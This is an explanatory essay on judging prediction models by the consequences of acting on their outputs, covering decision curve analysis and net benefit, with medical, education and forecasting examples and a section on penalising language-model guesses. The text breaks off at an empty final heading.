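# Judging a model by its accuracy or by the actions its output triggers

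## From a model's score to an action and its effects

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a score, usually the estimated probability of some event. Hospitals use such models to find patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Schools use them to find students likely to drop out, and courts use them to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear for trial. Developers test a model on past cases with known outcomes and report how closely its predictions match them.

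A good result on an accuracy test is evidence about a model's scores, but it doesn't show how useful the model is in practice, because somebody has to act on the scores before they can help anyone. In *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked at deployed systems in criminal justice, health care and education, many of which predict reasonably well, and called the evidence that they improve outcomes "slim or inconsistent at best".

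### The chain from score to outcome

Raji and colleagues divide the path from prediction to outcome into steps. The model computes a risk score from the data on a case. A threshold then turns the score into a label, such as "high risk" for everyone above 20%. The label may trigger a page to a nurse or put a student's name on a list. Someone then chooses among the available actions, and the action may or may not change the outcome. The score can affect the outcome only through these steps. Telling a nurse that a patient has an 80% risk of sepsis, for example, can help the patient only if it leads to treatment, such as antibiotics.

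Each step from a model's score to a patient's outcome can fail. If a hospital sets the threshold for paging a nurse too high, patients with sepsis go unflagged, while a threshold that is too low produces many pages about patients who do not have it. A correct page can arrive when every nurse on the ward is busy. A nurse who has answered dozens of false pages may ignore a true one, which is known as alert fatigue. Even when a nurse responds at once, the treatment may make no difference. Any of the last three problems can prevent a model from helping patients, even if it scores every patient correctly.

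For some decisions, a prediction is enough. Raji and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella, who needs only the forecast because everyone knows that umbrellas keep rain off. Few interventions in hospitals or schools work as dependably as an umbrella does.

Wisconsin's public schools are an example of good prediction paired with uncertain intervention. Since 2012 the state's education department has estimated each student's chance of graduating from high school on time, for students in grades 5 to 8. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined nearly a decade of these scores and found that they sorted students accurately. About 97% of the students labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 70% of those labelled high risk and roughly 90% statewide.

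To find out whether the labels helped, the researchers compared students whose scores fell just on either side of a risk cut-off, since these students are much alike except for the label. The higher-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2% to 12%, so the labels may have had no effect. One possible reason, the researchers suggest, is that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a high-risk label into useful help. They also found that a simpler method, using only a student's school and district, would have identified students at least as suitable for help. Adding data on individual students made the predictions slightly more accurate, but the gain did not matter for choosing whom to support.

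An accurate model can also do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical case. A medical centre wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because the treatment has side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre doesn't treat them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy. Without it, they die earlier, as the model predicted.

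The survival gap between the two groups widens, so the model ranks patients at least as well after deployment as before. Staff who monitored only its predictive performance would conclude that nothing was wrong. Conversely, if doctors give an effective treatment to everyone the model flags, fewer of those patients suffer the predicted event, and the model's predictions start to look wrong because the treatment they prompted worked.

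### Measures of prediction

A made-up example helps define the common measures. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 have a disease. The base rate, which is the share of cases with the outcome, is then 10%. Two models each flag some of the 1,000 people for follow-up. A third option is to use no model and flag no one.

| | Model A | Model B | Flag no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, flagged (true positives) | 60 | 90 | 0 |
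| Healthy, flagged (false positives) | 40 | 240 | 0 |
| Diseased, not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy, not flagged (true negatives) | 860 | 660 | 900 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 75% | 90% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% | 0% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 27% | undefined |

Accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly. Model A correctly classifies 60 diseased and 860 healthy people out of 1,000, so its accuracy is 92%. Because 90% of the people are healthy, flagging no one would be 90% accurate, but it would find nobody who is ill. If only 1% of people had the disease, flagging no one would be 99% accurate.

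Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags. Model B flags 90 of the 100. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, and it is low for Model B, at 90 out of 330, or 27%. Staff experience this figure directly, as how often a flag turns out to be correct. Positive predictive value also falls as the base rate falls. If Model B kept the same error rates in a population where only 10 people in 1,000 had the disease, it would flag about 9 of them along with 264 healthy people, and its positive predictive value would drop to 3%.

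All three measures depend on the threshold. Two other measures describe the scores themselves. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the model gives a random person with the disease a higher score than a random person without it. The example contains 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. A model with an AUROC of 0.80 scores the person with the disease higher in 72,000 of them. Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which corresponds to about 45,000 pairs. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 20% risk to 100 people and 20 of them have the disease, it is well calibrated at that level. If 40 of them have the disease, the model underestimates their risk.

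A model can rank patients well by risk and still give inaccurate probabilities. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) evaluates ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data covered 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. ADNEX had a high AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Doctors often use a 10% risk as the threshold for advanced surgery. At that threshold, the model flagged 578 women, 414 of them correctly, which gives a sensitivity of 95%, a positive predictive value of 72% and an accuracy of 79%.

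If ADNEX's probabilities were all divided by 100, no woman's estimated risk could exceed 1%, so no one would reach the threshold for advanced surgery, not even women who almost certainly have cancer. The AUROC would still be 0.91, because the order of the scores would not change. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

The same limitation applies to Models A and B. Based on the table, they could be a single model with two thresholds, a strict one that flags the 100 highest scores and a loose one that flags the 330 highest. Their AUROC would then be identical, so it could not help a hospital choose between them.

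### Choosing between Model A and Model B

Model A's accuracy is 17 percentage points higher than Model B's because it makes 80 errors and Model B makes 250. Accuracy counts every error equally, whether it is a missed disease or a needless flag. Choosing a model by accuracy would be right if both kinds of error did the same harm, but Van Calster and colleagues note that in medicine they almost never do.

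Compared with Model A, Model B finds 30 more people with the disease and wrongly flags 200 more healthy ones, or between six and seven false flags for each additional case found. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, pose the same kind of problem with a cancer test that would spare 25 healthy people a biopsy but miss three cancers. Whether such a trade is good depends on how bad it is to miss a case and on what happens to a person after a flag, and sensitivity and AUROC measure neither. Net benefit, which Vickers and colleagues recommend, includes a judgement about both in the score.

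*Predicting documented prior intentional self-harm in emergency departments* describes a model with a positive predictive value of 25.6%, close to Model B's. In its intended use, a flag prompts the clinician to ask one more question, which takes about 30 seconds. If Model B's flags were used the same way, its 200 extra false flags would take up 100 minutes of clinical time for every 1,000 patients, and 30 more patients with the condition would be identified. Most hospitals would accept that, although a needless question about self-harm can intrude on a patient's privacy and strain the relationship with the clinician. If each flag instead triggered a formal psychiatric consultation, the extra false flags would lead to 200 unnecessary consultations, and Model A might be the only one the department could accept.

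In a second case, researchers at Stanford built a model that predicts which hospital patients are likely to die within 12 months, so that staff can offer them a conversation about their wishes for care. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022) reports the team's estimate that a conversation with a correctly chosen patient saves about $8,400 and one with a wrongly chosen patient costs about $3,300. Applied to the table, those figures give Model A a gain of $372,000 and Model B a loss of $36,000. A model breaks even at a positive predictive value of about 28%, and Model B's is slightly lower. A hospital that cared more about sparing patients unwanted treatments than about money could reach a different answer from the same counts.

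Even this sum is right only if staff can hold every conversation the model's output triggers. Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, gives the example of a workflow with 21 steps, three people and seven handoffs over 48 hours. When staff are short, the ranking of models can change again. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation based on sepsis data from eight hospitals. Under some conditions, more of the patients who needed care received it with a model that had an AUROC of 0.806 than with one that had an AUROC of 0.826.

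### When the output is already an action

In all of these cases, the model's output has an effect only if a person acts on it. People therefore stop some of the model's errors as well as some of its correct outputs. A nurse may ignore a true alert, but may also dismiss a false one and spare a patient unnecessary treatment.

Fewer people check an AI agent's output before it takes effect. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, for example by sending email, editing files or running code. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes tools for perception, which let an agent read data, from tools for reasoning and tools for action, and the action tools most widen what an agent can do in the world. The model outputs a command, and software carries it out. If a predictive model wrongly marks an invoice as due, a clerk may notice before paying it, but an agent with access to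 the company's bank account may send the money before anyone notices the mistake.

The share of correct outputs is therefore an even weaker guide for agents than for predictors. If errors are independent, an agent that takes the right action 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. Errors also range in severity from a misspelt file name to a deleted database, and a simple success rate gives them all the same weight.

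The effects of a model's output depend heavily on the software around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness holds the passwords, supplies the tools and determines whether a proposed command runs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a model may do well on a benchmark even though a company deploys it in a harness that grants far too much access. Testing the model alone would miss this, much as testing the accuracy of a sepsis score would miss that a hospital has too few nurses to act on it.

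A company can require a person's approval before the agent acts. How much protection this gives depends on what the person sees and when. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a user who approves a general plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, and if the agent has done something irreversible before it asks, the exchange is "notification rather than control". Developers cannot find every fault beforehand either. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that no one can list all the sequences of actions open to a flexible agent, so people need to supervise agents while they run. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that people can always do so at the speed and scale at which agents work, and warns that emergency shut-offs and rollbacks may fail once an agent has taken an irreversible step.

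## Decision curve analysis: scoring a model by the cost of its errors

Decision curve analysis scores a model such as A or B by weighing the cases it finds against the patients it flags needlessly. The first step is to set the level of risk at which a doctor would act.

### From a threshold to net benefit

Suppose that acting on a person with the disease does an amount of good, G, compared with leaving the person alone, and that acting on a healthy person does an amount of harm, H. For a person whose risk is p, the expected gain from acting is

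p × G − (1 − p) × H

The gain is positive when the risk is high and negative when it is low. In between lies a risk at which the gain is zero, so a doctor would be indifferent between acting and not acting. This is the threshold probability, or pt. Setting the expression to zero and rearranging it gives

pt / (1 − pt) = H / G

The left-hand side is the threshold as odds. A threshold of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so a doctor who would act at a 10% risk treats a missed case as nine times as bad as a needless intervention.

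Vickers and colleagues set the threshold by asking how many biopsies a doctor would carry out to find one aggressive prostate cancer. Many doctors can answer that, though few think in odds. A urologist who answers "no more than ten" would accept nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, which is a threshold of 10%. One who answers 20 has a threshold of 5%.

The same odds can score a model. If doctors act on every flag, a model with TP true positives and FP false positives does a total good of TP × G − FP × H. Dividing by G and by the number of people, n, gives the net benefit:

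net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt)

The score has no separate term for missed cases because a person the model fails to flag fares the same as they would with no model, and having no model scores zero. A missed case still lowers the score, since it means one fewer true positive.

The formula determines whether to use the cancer test that would spare 25 healthy men a biopsy but miss three cancers. At a threshold of 10%, three missed cancers are as bad as 27 needless biopsies, so using the test is slightly worse than giving everyone a biopsy. Above about 11%, using the test is better.

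Critics of accuracy were making a similar argument in 1884. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps made 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a district and got 96.6% of them right. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that never forecasting a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley had forecast 100 tornadoes, of which 28 occurred, and had missed another 23. Later that year the philosopher C. S. Peirce published a formula for the average profit per forecast, possibly the first mathematical treatment of what a weather forecast is worth. Few people living in those districts would have disputed that a missed tornado is more than 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, and above that ratio Finley's forecasts have a higher net benefit than never forecasting a tornado.

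Meteorologists later developed the idea into the cost-loss model, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Suppose a fruit grower can pay $100 to protect a crop that would otherwise lose $1,000 in value in an unexpected frost. Paying is worthwhile whenever the chance of frost exceeds 100/1,000, or 10%. Protection gains the grower $900 on a frosty night and wastes $100 on a mild one, so the break-even odds of frost are again 1 to 9.

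Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, applied this reasoning to medical prediction models. Earlier decision-analytic methods for assessing a model's consequences often required researchers to collect additional information, but theirs needed only the data set used to test the model. They calculated net benefit at many thresholds and plotted the results as a curve, first for models that predict whether prostate cancer has spread to the seminal vesicles.

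### Reading a decision curve

Model A flags 60 people with the disease and 40 without it, so its net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.060 − 0.040 × 1/9, or 0.056. Model B flags 90 people with the disease and 240 without it, so its net benefit at the same threshold is 0.090 − 0.240 × 1/9, or 0.063. The table repeats the calculation at other thresholds and adds the two strategies that need no model.

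| Threshold probability | False positives that cancel one true positive | Model A | Model B | Act on everyone | Act on no one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.060 | 0.088 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.058 | 0.077 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.050 | 0.030 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | 0.043 | −0.013 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.4 | −0.033 | −0.470 | −2.000 | 0 |

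A decision curve plots these columns, with the threshold on the horizontal axis and net benefit on the vertical axis. At any threshold, the strategy with the highest line is best. In the example, acting on everyone is best at thresholds below 1.5%, Model B is best from there to about 13%, Model A is best from there to 60%, and acting on no one is best above that.

The curves cross at 13% because Model B flags 230 more people than Model A and finds 30 more cases. If Model B flags everyone Model A flags, 13% of the extra people have the disease, and following them up is worthwhile only for a doctor who would act at a lower risk than that. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives matching rules for the two default strategies. A model beats acting on no one when its positive predictive value is above the threshold, and it beats acting on everyone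 when the rate of disease among the people it does not flag is below the threshold. Model B's positive predictive value is 27%, and 10 of the 670 people it does not flag (1.5%) are ill, so it is better than both defaults at thresholds between 1.5% and 27%.

Models A and B flag the same people at every threshold, so only the weight on false positives changes from row to row. When a model outputs probabilities, the threshold also determines who is flagged. At 10%, the model flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%, and at 20% it flags fewer people. Net benefit therefore depends on calibration as well as ranking, whereas AUROC depends only on ranking.

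Net benefit is measured in true positives per person. Model B's 0.063 is equivalent to finding 63 people with the disease in every 1,000 with no false positives. Where doctors currently act on everyone, net benefit is easier to understand as interventions avoided. At a 10% threshold, using Model B on 1,000 people spares 660 healthy people a follow-up but misses 10 cases, each of which counts as much as nine needless follow-ups. This is equivalent to avoiding 570 follow-ups without missing a case.

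The same calculation shows a smaller benefit for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model with an AUROC of 0.91. At the 10% threshold, its net benefit among the 894 women is 0.443, compared with 0.428 if all of them had advanced surgery. The difference is equivalent to sparing 13 in every 100 women unnecessary advanced surgery without missing a cancer.

A decision curve is useful only over thresholds that somebody might hold. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues use a range of 5% to 20% and show how a urologist might defend it. About 4% of biopsies cause an infection, so the risk of an aggressive cancer should exceed that before a patient has one. About 5% of all 70-year-olds have such a cancer, yet nobody proposes a biopsy for all of them. At the other end, few patients would refuse a biopsy at a risk above 20%. If one model has the highest net benefit across the whole range, it is the best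 choice for every patient whose threshold falls within it, so the urologist doesn't have to pick one correct threshold. If the curves cross inside the range, as those of Models A and B would, the choice depends on preferences.

Established models sometimes fail this test. Vickers and colleagues cite a British comparison of two models for predicting cardiovascular disease. At one common cut-off, the long-used Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less, so doctors who followed it would have done no better than by treating nobody. QRISK, a model built on British patients, had a higher net benefit.

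### What other measures assume about errors

Every common measure of a classifier implies an assumption about the cost of errors. Flores and colleagues make these assumptions explicit by writing each measure as an average of the expected cost of a model's errors over different thresholds.

Accuracy counts a missed case and a needless flag as equally bad, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. At that threshold, Model A has a net benefit of 0.02 and Model B has a net benefit of −0.15. Adding 0.90, the share of people who are healthy, gives the models' accuracies, 0.92 and 0.75. Choosing Model A because it is more accurate is therefore the same as choosing it for a doctor who would not act until the disease was more likely than not.

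AUROC has no fixed threshold. For a calibrated model, it amounts to an average over thresholds weighted by how often the model outputs each score, a result that Flores and colleagues take from the statistician David Hand. If a model gives most patients a risk between 2% and 5%, its AUROC mainly reflects decisions at thresholds in that range, even if the treatment is a dangerous operation that no one would consider for a risk below 30%. Training a different model on the same patients would change the weights, even though the disease and the operation stayed the same.

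The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Up to a constant factor, the Brier score averages the loss from wrong decisions over all thresholds from 0% to 100%, with equal weight on each. Half of the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, at which a needless intervention is worse than a missed case. For prostate biopsy, where the relevant thresholds are 5% to 20%, 85% of the weight would fall outside that range. Log loss, which most developers use to train classifiers, puts still more weight on thresholds near 0% and 100%.

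Flores and colleagues had an AI model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences to find out which measures researchers report. Among papers with a binary classifier, 55.8% of those at ICML (general machine learning) and 61.3% of those at FAccT (fairness and accountability) reported accuracy. At CHIL (health), 78.8% reported AUROC and 33.6% reported accuracy. Fewer than 15% of papers used the Brier score or log loss to evaluate a classifier. The researchers checked only a handful of papers by hand and found the labels good for accuracy and AUROC but debatable for some other measures, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

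Flores and colleagues argue that these habits do not fit the decisions classifiers usually inform, in which each case is decided separately and the threshold is known only roughly. Accuracy would suit a decision in which both kinds of error are equally bad, and AUROC would suit one in which staff can act on only a limited number of cases and that limit varies.

### The dispute over the Brier score

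Because the Brier score rewards both good ranking and good calibration, some medical researchers have used it to recommend models for clinical use. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, aimed to show that this can lead to seriously wrong recommendations. They imagined a disease that affects 20% of patients and is fatal if missed but easy to cure if found, such as an aggressive infection that responds to antibiotics. A low threshold, such as 5%, is appropriate for such a disease. They compared two yes-or-no tests, two default strategies and several risk models, using calculated rather than clinical data.

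| Strategy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit at a 5% threshold (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Test with 50% sensitivity that clears 95% of healthy people | 0.140 | 0.098 |
| Test with 95% sensitivity that clears 50% of healthy people | 0.410 | 0.169 |
| Treat everyone | 0.800 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 0.200 | 0 |
| Model that underestimates risk | 0.154 | 0.148 |
| Model that overestimates risk | 0.171 | 0.158 |

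By the Brier score, the best strategy in the table is a test that misses half of the patients with a fatal disease, and treating no one is far better than treating everyone. Net benefit reverses both conclusions. It also reverses the order of the two models, because overestimating the risk of a deadly but curable disease is safer than underestimating it.

The comparison of the two tests makes the Brier score look a little worse than it should. A yes-or-no test gives no probabilities, so Assel and colleagues entered its results as 0% and 100%, which makes the Brier score equal to the test's error rate. When they used the actual rates of disease after a positive and a negative result, the gap narrowed, but the test that misses half of the cases still scored better, at 0.117 against 0.139.

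In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) defends the score as a measure of how close predictions are to patients' true risks. Its expected value is lowest only when every prediction equals the true risk. Net benefit at a single threshold lacks this property. If a model gives a 9% risk to a patient whose true risk is 2%, a doctor with a 10% threshold still makes the right decision, and net benefit is unaffected. The error does worsen the expected Brier score, and it would lead a doctor with a 5% threshold to the wrong decision.

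Hoessly also warns against reading too much into a model's Brier score. If patients' true risks were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, a perfect model would score about 0.167, and a mediocre model could score better than that in a population with mostly low risks. Brier scores are therefore only safe to compare within one population.

Assel and colleagues accept that the Brier score measures the overall quality of predictions, and they have used it in the early stages of building models. They object to using it to decide whether a hospital should adopt a model.

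Flores and colleagues accept the objection and change the score. If reasonable thresholds run from 5% to 20%, they argue, the average should cover only those thresholds. They raise every prediction below 5% to 5%, lower every prediction above 20% to 20%, and compute the Brier score. They then subtract the score a perfect forecaster would get under the same limits and rescale for the width of the range. Changing the predictions this way loses nothing important, because every doctor whose threshold is in the range would treat a patient with a 60% risk the same as one with a 25% risk. When Flores and colleagues recreated the infection example, this bounded score ranked the strategies almost exactly as net benefit at 5% did. The exception was treating everyone, which does well at a 5% threshold but has no net benefit at 20%.

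Flores and colleagues also tried it on real data, comparing four models that could help doctors decide which women to offer tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Published risk thresholds for offering the drug range from 1.66% to 3%, and the researchers had trained one of the models with a 2% threshold in mind. That model had the worst ordinary Brier score, at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the other three, and its AUROC of 0.591 was below the best model's 0.606. But between 1.66% and 3%, its bounded Brier score was about 18% better than the others', so a clinic choosing by ordinary Brier score or AUROC would have rejected the best model for this decision.

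*Weighted Brier Score* (Zhu, Zheng and Chan, 2024) also adapts the score to clinical use, by giving more weight to thresholds near the one an expert considers most likely. Flores and colleagues object that the expert must then also specify how quickly the weight should decrease away from that threshold, which is much harder than naming the lowest and highest plausible thresholds.

A smaller disagreement remains about whether to average net benefit across thresholds. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1 and lets only the penalty for a false positive vary with the threshold. If two patients value survival equally but one dreads the side effects of treatment, correct treatment does that patient less good overall, yet it counts as 1 for both. Flores and colleagues conclude that net benefits at different thresholds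 are in different units and should not be averaged. The bounded Brier score avoids this problem by fixing the loss from an untreated disease and letting the burden of treatment vary. The disagreement doesn't matter for a hospital with one agreed threshold, because the two methods rank models identically there.

### Whether net benefit needs significance tests

Few published decision curves include confidence intervals, and statisticians disagree about whether they should. In the running example, Model B's net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.008 higher than Model A's. If Model B flags everyone that Model A flags, the 95% confidence interval for this difference with 1,000 people runs from about −0.003 to 0.019. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not significant by the usual standard. Reaching significance would take about twice as many people with the same pattern of results.

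Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, argue for taking the option with the higher expected benefit, here Model B, even if its advantage is not statistically significant. They compare the choice to taking one of two buses home when one route takes 30 minutes on average and the other 35. A passenger in a hurry has to take one of them and has no reason to prefer the slower, so they should take the faster one even if the difference in recorded times is not significant. A doctor with a patient in the room is in a similar position, because refusing to use a model until its advantage is significant means continuing with current practice, which on the available evidence is the worse choice.

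Other statisticians have published tests and confidence intervals for net benefit, and some argue that policymakers need to know how uncertain an estimate is, especially where the current policy is to treat no one. The bus argument is weaker there because introducing a model, unlike switching buses, takes resources. Vickers and colleagues allow for this by subtracting a "test harm" from net benefit. If Model B required a scan for every patient and Model A did not, Model B would lose its lead at the 10% threshold unless doctors were willing to scan at least 129 people to find one case. Vickers and colleagues also accept that a confidence interval can help show whether more research is needed. A hospital could reasonably adopt Model B now and keep collecting data on both models.

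### When the formula's assumptions fail

Net benefit is calculated from predictions and outcomes in past data. Nobody observes what doctors do with the flags or what happens to the patients as a result, so the formula relies on assumptions about both. Each of these assumptions can change which model is better.

One assumption is that people act as the score indicates. Vickers and colleagues acknowledge that an anxious doctor may recommend a biopsy even when the predicted risk is low, and they suggest studying how a model affects actual decisions. If staff ignored the same share of each model's flags at random, both net benefits would shrink by that share and the models' ranking would not change. But Model B produces more than three times as many flags, most of them false, and staff may tire of them. At a 10% threshold, Model B has the lower net benefit if staff act on its flags less than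 88% as often as on Model A's.

The formula also assumes that staff can act on every flag. Suppose a clinic can follow up only 100 of the 1,000 people. Model A flags exactly 100. If staff work through Model B's 330 flags in no particular order, they will reach about 27 people with the disease and 73 without it. At a 10% threshold, Model B's realised net benefit, the part that can be achieved within such limits, is 0.019, compared with 0.056 for Model A. When the number of follow-ups is fixed, the relative cost of errors no longer affects the ranking. Flores and colleagues show that the total cost is then a constant minus the number of true positives, so the best model is the one that puts the most cases among the 100.

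The assumption about treatment is the hardest to check, because the treatment's effect enters the analysis only through the choice of threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. If the drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth, a patient needs a 10% risk before the benefit matches the harm. If it cuts the risk by a fifth, a 5% risk is enough. A doctor who overestimates the drug will use too low a threshold. If the doctor assumed a reduction of a tenth but the true reduction were a twentieth, the right threshold would be 20% instead of 10%. In the running example, that error would lead the doctor to choose Model B when Model A was better. If the drug did nothing, no threshold would justify its use, but the decision curve would look the same.

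Net benefit also assumes that treatment helps every true positive equally. Assel and colleagues list this as a limitation, and the assumption fails whenever the patients at highest risk are not the ones who respond best. A favourable decision curve is therefore best read as showing that the model would help if people acted on it, had time to, and had a treatment that worked about as well as the threshold implies. This is still more than an accuracy figure offers, because researchers at least have to state the threshold, and others can challenge it.

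### The case for measures without a fixed threshold

The best argument for measures such as AUROC and the Brier score is that people disagree about thresholds. Experts cannot agree on one for tamoxifen, and patients with the same risk of prostate cancer differ in how they feel about a biopsy. A developer may also sell one model to hospitals that will use it for different treatments. A model that suits one threshold can be poor at others. In the tamoxifen example, the model that did best between 1.66% and 3% did worst over the full range, and a hospital that later reused it for a riskier treatment would be worse off than with any of the other models.

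According to Flores and colleagues, AUROC became popular in machine learning when common methods produced badly calibrated scores, and developers found a measure of ranking alone useful. A hospital with enough data of its own can correct a model's probabilities without changing the order of its patients, but this correction can't fix a poor ranking. A developer who doesn't yet know where a model will be used therefore has good reason to look at ranking first.

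Vickers and colleagues reply that a model is useless for decisions until somebody has a threshold. If no one can tell whether a 40% risk of cancer is high or low, no one can use the number to decide on a biopsy. When people disagree about the threshold, that is a reason to examine a range, as a decision curve does, and a range is much easier to agree on than a single value. Their reply seems right for a hospital deciding whether to adopt a model, but less so for a developer at an early stage. Disagreement about thresholds is no reason to prefer accuracy, which fixes the threshold at 50%, a value hardly anyone in medicine would choose.

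It is less clear whether developers should train models on net benefit from the start. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, propose that doing so will sometimes produce more useful models than minimising squared error, citing preliminary evidence. However, in earlier work by Pfohl and colleagues, which Flores and colleagues summarise, ordinary training followed by recalibration gave the highest net benefit. Targeting the relevant threshold helped in the tamoxifen model, but that result comes from a single data set.

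### Penalising a language model's wrong answers

The same odds appear in a proposal for testing language models. Most tests give a model one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this encourages models to state falsehoods confidently. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit.

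They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target, t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. If a model has a probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. This is the doctor's calculation again, with answering in place of treating and a wrong answer in place of a false positive. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1 point, 75% gives 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 90% gives 9. Ordinary grading is the case in which t is zero. In medicine the threshold is often low, because a missed disease is worse than a needless test, and the penalty is a fraction of a point. For a question on which a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer, the target is above 50% and the penalty exceeds 1.

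Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 70 right, while a more cautious one answers 60, gets 57 right and declines the rest. The first model has the higher accuracy across all 100 questions, 70% to 57%. But the cautious model scores higher with a target of 50%, by 54 points to 40, and with a target of 75%, by 48 points to −20. The two models tie at a target of about 33%, just as Models A and B tie at a threshold of 13%.

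Exam boards have long used such penalties, including in India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* adds the requirement that the test state the penalty in its instructions. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a wrong answer does in practice, but that harm varies with the user and the task, and developers would never agree on one figure. If each question states its penalty, even an arbitrary one, a single model can do well on all of them by adjusting how readily it answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call tests that state their penalties "open rubric" evaluations in the later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

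The proposal targets existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's software fixes work. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that a few extra tests of uncertainty will not be enough while the main leaderboards still reward lucky guesses.

A model can benefit from a stated target only if it can adjust to it, and training models to do so has proved difficult. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt by Wu and colleagues in which models failed to learn different behaviour for different targets. Other methods train a model to report its confidence alongside each answer, but a separate rule is still needed to determine whether that confidence is high enough to act on. The 2026 paper's method instead trains the model to answer or abstain according to the target in the prompt.

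## Simulations of limited capacity to act

Before a hospital adopts a model, researchers can estimate how much net benefit it would lose because staff can't follow up every flag. They simulate what staff with limited time would have done with the model's predictions for past patients.

In the running example, Model A already did better than Model B when staff could follow up only 100 flagged people, chosen at random. If staff could follow up only 50, they would reach 30 people with the disease using Model A and about 14 using Model B. At a 10% threshold, the net benefit would be 0.028 for Model A and 0.010 for Model B, whereas Model B has the higher net benefit when there is no limit.

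| Follow-ups available | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.056 | 0.019 |
| 200 | 0.056 | 0.038 |
| 330 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

Model A's results stop improving at 100 follow-ups because staff have seen everyone it flags by then. Model B overtakes it only when staff can follow up about 290 people.

Much of the loss comes from the random order. If Models A and B are one model with two thresholds, the same 50 people have the highest scores under both, so a clinic that starts with the highest scores would get the same result from either threshold. That result would probably be better than 0.028, since disease should be more common among people with the highest scores. If 40 of the top 50 people were ill, for instance, net benefit would be 0.039. If A and B are separate models, the clinic needs to know how many of the 50 people each model scores highest are ill, and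 it cannot get this from the counts of true and false positives.

Staff can't always work in order of score. Chan and colleagues point out that many services fill places through online portals or on a first-come, first-served basis, and that some consider it unfair to rank people who have all asked for help. Alerts also arrive one at a time, so a nurse paged at nine in the morning doesn't know whether a sicker patient will trigger another alert at noon.

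### Realised net benefit

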